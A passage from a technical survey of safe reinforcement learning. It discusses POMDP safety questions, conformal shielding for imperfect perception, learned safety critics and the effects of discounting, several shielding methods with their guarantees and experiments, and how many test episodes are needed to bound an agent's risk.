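| Can some policy be safe with probability 1? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can some policy be safe with positive probability? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can some policy be safe with probability at least a given number? | polynomial time | undecidable |

Working only with sets of possible states can give the wrong answer to the second question. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is in a permanently safe state or a dangerous one. The set containing both can always lead to a bad state, so a search over sets treats failure as certain, even though the agent may well be safe forever. Chatterjee and colleagues instead use the sets to find the individual states from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. They then check whether the agent has a positive probability of reaching one of these states without visiting a bad state first.

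The last entry in the table, a result cited from earlier work, means that no program can answer the question correctly for every POMDP and every threshold. With a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable because there are only finitely many observation histories, so a program can in principle try every deterministic policy.

### A shield for uncertain perception

A POMDP also requires the designer to know how likely each observation is in each state. If the observations are camera images, nobody can write these probabilities down. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead assume that a neural network estimates the state from each image, and they use conformal prediction to allow for its mistakes.

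Conformal prediction replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. The designer runs the network on images for which the true state is known. In a simple version, the designer records the probability the network assigned to the true state in each image, then chooses a cut-off that this probability meets in slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of the images. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability meets the cut-off. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α if the new image comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

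The shield starts from a rule for an agent with perfect perception. This rule allows an action if the agent can still keep its risk over the next n steps to at most λ. The conformal shield allows an action only if the rule allows it in every state in the set. If no action is allowed, the run ends.

Scarbro and colleagues prove an overall guarantee only for perfect perception. If the start is safe and the agent never gets stuck, its risk over m steps is at most

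1 − (1 − λ)^m

For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 0.96, which is almost no guarantee. To bring it down to 0.05, λ would have to be about 0.0017. Looking further ahead does not improve the bound, although it may make a particular system safer.

For imperfect perception, they aim to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the risk after a single allowed action is at most λ if perception is perfect from then on. They have not proved this, because the calibration images come from an agent that acts at random, while a shielded agent visits different states and so sees different images. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent and recalibrating, perhaps several times, but leave this for future work.

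Even if the guarantee held, the shield could force an agent to repeat a risky action until it reached a bad state. Suppose the walker's set in the fog is always {A, B}, and the shield looks ahead without limit and allows each action a risk of up to 0.15. It blocks heading for the valley, which has a risk of 0.2 from A, but allows taking the path, which has a risk of 0.145 from either state. The walker therefore has to keep taking the path until she falls.

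In the experiments, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway. A small simulated robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft and supplied 5,500 images, 15% of which were used for calibration. The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five distances from the line and three headings. At each step the aircraft goes left, right or straight on, and it fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The researchers measured how often the network predicted each set of states, added these frequencies to the model, and used PRISM to compute the probabilities of failing and getting stuck within 30 steps.

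The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with an ordinary shield, which used only the network's single best estimate. Raising the required coverage of the sets from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced it further, but the larger sets also left the aircraft stuck more often. At 95%, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield, but at the higher levels it completed fewer. Part of the drop in failures at those levels comes from runs that ended early, which is an advantage only if the aircraft can safely stop and call for help, as it usually can while taxiing but not in flight.

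The calculation also treats the network's errors as independent from one step to the next. On a real camera, glare or a dirty lens could cause errors for many steps in a row, and the aircraft would then have far less chance to recover than in the model.

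## Learning the safety value without a model

A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, and a surgical robot may sense its surroundings only through a camera. Nobody can list the states of such a system, let alone bound every transition probability. A safety critic is a function C(s, a), usually a neural network, that learns from experience, without a model, to predict the probability of reaching a bad state after action a in state s. A perfect critic would therefore equal 1 − Q*(s, a).

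### The update rule

Set C to 1 in the bad states. Whenever the agent takes an action a in any other state s, lands in s′ and chooses a next action a′, the program computes a target

y = γ · C(s′, a′)

and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

new C(s, a) = C(s, a) + α · (y − C(s, a))

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The discount γ is at most 1, and harm k steps away counts as γ^k.

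Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.1, and the critic starts at 0 everywhere except X. If the walker's first climb kills her, C(A, climb) rises from 0 to 0.1. If the next climb takes another walker to the ridge, C(A, climb) falls to 0.09, because C is still 0 at the ridge. Deaths on the descent later raise C(B, descend), and further climbs then add that risk to C(A, climb). If the critic is a neural network, the program adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between C(s, a) and y.

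Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki added a learned risk estimate to reinforcement learning in 2005. Another line of work began in control theory, where Hamilton-Jacobi analysis finds the states from which a controller can keep a system within its limits. That computation becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions, so *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) adapted the analysis to reinforcement learning.

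*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic on an easy task where failures do little damage, then uses it to reject dangerous actions while the agent learns a harder task. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate recovery policy that takes over when the critic's estimate of the risk exceeds a limit. In simulation, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

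### Why late harm looks like less harm

Suppose one action causes harm at step 10 with probability 0.6, and another causes harm at step 1 with probability 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first scores 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.209 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Discounting makes the first action look less than half as risky as the second, even though it is more likely to cause harm.

The critic ranks the two correctly if 0.6 · γ¹⁰ > 0.5 · γ, which means γ must be above (5/6)^(1/9), or about 0.98. More generally, take two policies with risks r < R, and let T be the average time of the harm under the riskier policy, in the runs where harm occurs. The ranking is correct whenever

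γ^(T−1) > r/R

With risks of 0.10 and 0.11 and T = 1,000, this requires a discount of about 0.9999. Every finite MDP has some discount below 1 at which a safest policy ranks first, because there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. But to calculate that discount, the designer would need to know the risks that the critic is supposed to learn.

In practice, designers have used much lower values of γ. Srinivasan and colleagues use 0.7 by default, and Thananjeyan and colleagues use values from 0.5 to 0.85. With γ = 0.7, certain death seven steps away scores only 0.082, which is below Srinivasan and colleagues' default limit of 0.1. The same settings fail for the walker who climbs and returns forever. An exact critic of her policy would score climbing at 0.081 and returning at 0.057, so both actions would pass at every step even though she is certain to fall eventually.

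Discounting gives the update a single solution, because with γ below 1 a full update brings any two critics closer together by at least a factor of γ. Without discounting (γ = 1), the update has many solutions, like the optimality equation, so a wrong initial guess for the valley never changes. Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount into the Hamilton-Jacobi update to make its solution unique, though *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises their discounting as ad hoc. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a high discount spread the predicted risk across so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

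### Whose risk the critic measures

The next action a′ in the update comes from the agent's policy, so the critic learns the risk of that policy. If the walker always returns from the ridge, an undiscounted critic gives climbing a risk of 1, although its minimal risk is 0.145. Crossing, with a risk of 0.2, then looks much safer than climbing.

Srinivasan and colleagues expected this kind of pessimism from data that include an agent's early, nearly random behaviour, because a cautious action looks dangerous if reckless ones usually followed it. They therefore collect the critic's data with a policy that the critic already restricts. *Recovery RL* likewise measures the combined behaviour of its task and recovery policies. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this can make the shield block actions that a better policy could have recovered from.

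To estimate the minimal risk instead, the program can use the lowest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there:

y = γ · (min over actions a′ of C(s′, a′))

This introduces a new error, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.1, and the critic estimates each risk from 100 separate trials. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 0.057 on average. The update then passes this error back to earlier states.

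Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the larger estimate of the risk. In the example, if each critic had its own 100 trials per action, the lowest of the ten larger estimates would average about 0.079. Critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement is usually smaller. Taking the larger estimate can also overstate the risk when there are few actions.

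### Learning from rare harm

If an action is fatal once in a thousand times, a critic that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001, while one that predicts the correct risk has an error of 0.000999. Training to reduce this error therefore does little to move the prediction from 0 to the correct risk. A typical batch of a few hundred examples also contains no deaths.

One remedy is to collect examples of harm on purpose. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues added noise to the arm's movements near the blocks. Even so, only 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions involved a violation. Their method still worked well with 1,000 transitions, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate, but got worse with fewer. It did much worse without training on such data beforehand.

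Deliberate accidents are acceptable in a simulator or with toy blocks, but they change the data the critic learns from. If the designer steers the robot towards obstacles, the data contain many collisions but may provide little information about the unusual accidents that happen during normal work.

### Guarantees that depend on the critic

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their agent's discounted risk stays below the limit throughout the second task. They assume that the critic is exact, that its training data cover every state and action in the new task, and that a safe state always has an action that can lead to another safe state. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to a bad state does so with probability above the limit. Climbing violates this assumption when the limit is 0.1, because its immediate risk is 0.05. The walker's case also shows that an agent can have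 a low discounted risk and still be certain to die.

*ProSh* replaces the exact critic with one whose error is at most Δ for every state and action. Its backup critic estimates the lowest achievable expected cost. The shield mixes the agent's choice with the action that looks safest until the expected cost fits the budget carried in the state. If the starting budget is large enough for the safest-looking policy, the expected discounted cost is at most

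budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

The bound holds during and after training, but it is very sensitive to Δ. The experiments use γ = 0.995, which multiplies Δ by 400 in the bound. With a budget of 10, an error of 0.025 doubles the bound. If the only cost is 1 for entering a bad state, the critic has to be accurate to within 0.000025 everywhere to keep the excess below 0.01.

Random exploration adds another term to the bound. If the agent takes random actions 1% of the time and each step costs at most 1, this term is about 134. The highest possible total cost is only 200, so the bound gives little information about noisy training.

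In six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, *ProSh* did much better than this bound suggests. In two tasks its cost stayed below the limit throughout, and in two more it did after the first few steps. In the remaining two, where a robot has to steer round hazards, the average cost stayed within the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. The theorem would guarantee these measured low costs only if someone had shown that Δ was small enough. *ProSh* also proves that its shield preserves the best achievable reward, but only for deterministic environments.

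### Spending the risk step by step

Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy purely for safety. Their cost function applies the discount only after a violation, so a violation counts the same whenever it occurs. At step t, the shield lets the agent's action through if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below an allowance εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

Their theorem bounds the total risk by ε if the allowances add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is also below ε. The proof leaves out part of the risk, because when the shield hands control to the backup policy, the agent faces that policy's risk at the start plus the allowances.

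For example, let ε = 0.15 and give each of 15 steps an allowance of 0.01. The walker starts at A, where the backup policy "climb, then descend" has a risk of 0.145, so both conditions hold. Now suppose that the valley offers an optional gamble with a risk of 0.009, which she can take at every step. Each gamble is within its allowance, so the shield permits it. If she gambles at every opportunity, her total risk is about 0.23. The argument does support a weaker bound:

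total risk ≤ backup policy's risk at the start + sum of the allowances

Here that is 0.295. The original bound is correct when the start is certainly safe and the backup policy keeps it safe. Otherwise, the designer can subtract the backup policy's starting risk from ε and then divide up the rest.

The shield also needs an estimate of the risk it compares with the allowance. Without a model, the learner keeps a separate estimate of this risk for each number of remaining steps up to a horizon H. Like the finite-horizon recursion, this method needs no discount and has only one solution. It works if every action whose risk over unlimited time reaches the allowance also has a risk within H steps that reaches it. For the walker, the risk of climbing exceeds an allowance of 0.14 within six steps, but takes 11 steps to exceed an allowance of 0.1449.

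What Goodall and Belardinelli prove about safety during training depends on what the agent knows:

- If it knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee, with the correction above, applies from the first episode.
- If it estimates them, the guarantee applies with high probability once it has tried every action often enough. For 1,000 states, four actions, a horizon of 30 and an error of 0.01, their formula gives about 10¹¹ trials per action, up to a constant factor.
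- If it learns only the critic, they prove that the estimates converge in the long run, which doesn't limit the number of violations before then.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the learners in environments with small state spaces, measuring safety over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. The learners reached the required safety in almost all cases, with some shortfalls in the larger environments. For Seaquest and other tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli use a learned neural model, and the guarantees would hold only if that model were accurate enough.

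### Judging a whole manoeuvre

An agent can also choose among longer manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". Reinforcement learning calls these options. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic to estimate the probability that an option finishes safely. They start from a logic program that gives the safety of each single step. The target for an option is

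(safety of this step) × (1 if the option ends here, otherwise its estimated safety from the next state)

This equation provably has a single solution if every option ends within N steps, and N full updates reach it from any starting guess. Each option follows fixed rules, so its safety doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among options. Data collected under any policy for choosing options can therefore train the critic.

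The theorem does not bound the error of a learned critic or the agent's total risk. The shield multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If an agent is equally likely to choose an option with safety 0.9 and one with safety 0.1, the shield changes the probabilities of choosing them from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of a violation falls from 0.5 to 0.18, but the agent can still choose the dangerous option.

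The critic's score also excludes what happens after the option ends. If each of the walker's actions is a separate option, returning from the ridge scores 1 and descending scores 0.95, so the shield slightly favours returning. A single option in which she climbs to the ridge and then descends would score 0.855, the correct value. The designer therefore has to choose options long enough to include the danger.

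Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two maps in a city simulator, with ten runs per method. Pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours, and on one map the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, regardless of the action it chose. On that map, option shielding with a critic trained beforehand caused 98% fewer violations than a shield that judged single steps. With a critic that learned along with the agent, the reduction was 75%. On the larger map, option shielding with the critic that learned along with the agent caused 83% fewer violations than the better of the two other methods that reliably solved the task. The logic rules were correct and the sensors had no noise, so these figures do not measure how well the method handles errors in either.

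### Testing a learned value

The most informative test is on a small version of the task, where a program can compute V* with a known error. The designer trains the critic in the usual way and compares it with V*. Computing the exact risk of a policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk is also useful, because the size of the critic's errors does not determine how much they raise the policy's risk. In the running example, an exact critic of the minimal discounted risk with γ = 0.7 gives 0.071 at A instead of 0.145, but the policy still picks the right actions. With γ = 0.5, the critic gives 0.020 for returning and 0.025 for descending, so the walker returns every time and has a risk of 1.

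For a larger task, the designer can turn the critic into a safety estimate, v(s) = 1 − minₐ C(s, a), and check the certificate inequality on sampled states. With γ = 0.7, v is 0.929 at A and 0.965 at B. The average v after climbing from A is 0.5 × 0.929 + 0.45 × 0.965 = 0.899, which is below 0.929, so the check fails. An exact discounted critic fails the check wherever it predicts any risk, with a shortfall of C(s, a) · (1/γ − 1). As with barrier functions, if the shortfall is at most e per step, the probability of staying safe for T steps is still at least v(s) − eT.

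Without a model, the designer has to estimate the average over next states from repeated trials in a simulator. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million trials are enough to keep the error in one state to at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, though fewer will do if the next states have similar values. Testing only some of the states can also miss failures. If 299 randomly chosen states all pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of states would fail, but the agent may spend most of its time in those states.

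Counting violations tests the agent directly and requires no trust in the critic. The designer stops training, fixes the policy and the shield, and runs independent episodes. If the true risk per episode were p, the chance of seeing no violation in N episodes would be (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5% at N = 2,995. More violations require more episodes to support the same claim:

| Violations seen | Episodes needed for 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001 |
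|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The designer has to choose a row before the test. Someone who adds episodes after every failure until the agent passes has more than a 5% chance of approving an unsafe agent. An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true risk is 0.0005, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a violation. At 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

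By this standard, 100 episodes without a violation show only that the risk is below about 0.03. The result also applies only to episodes of the length tested, because no finite amount of experience can establish safety over unlimited time without further assumptions.

Recording what the critic predicted before each violation helps explain why the violation happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation occurred. In the simulated block-lifting task without a moving obstacle, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had usually predicted danger, though perhaps too late. When a real surgical robot had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the recovery policy was in control for none of the violations. A better recovery policy would not have helped there, because the critic's predictions had never triggered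 it.
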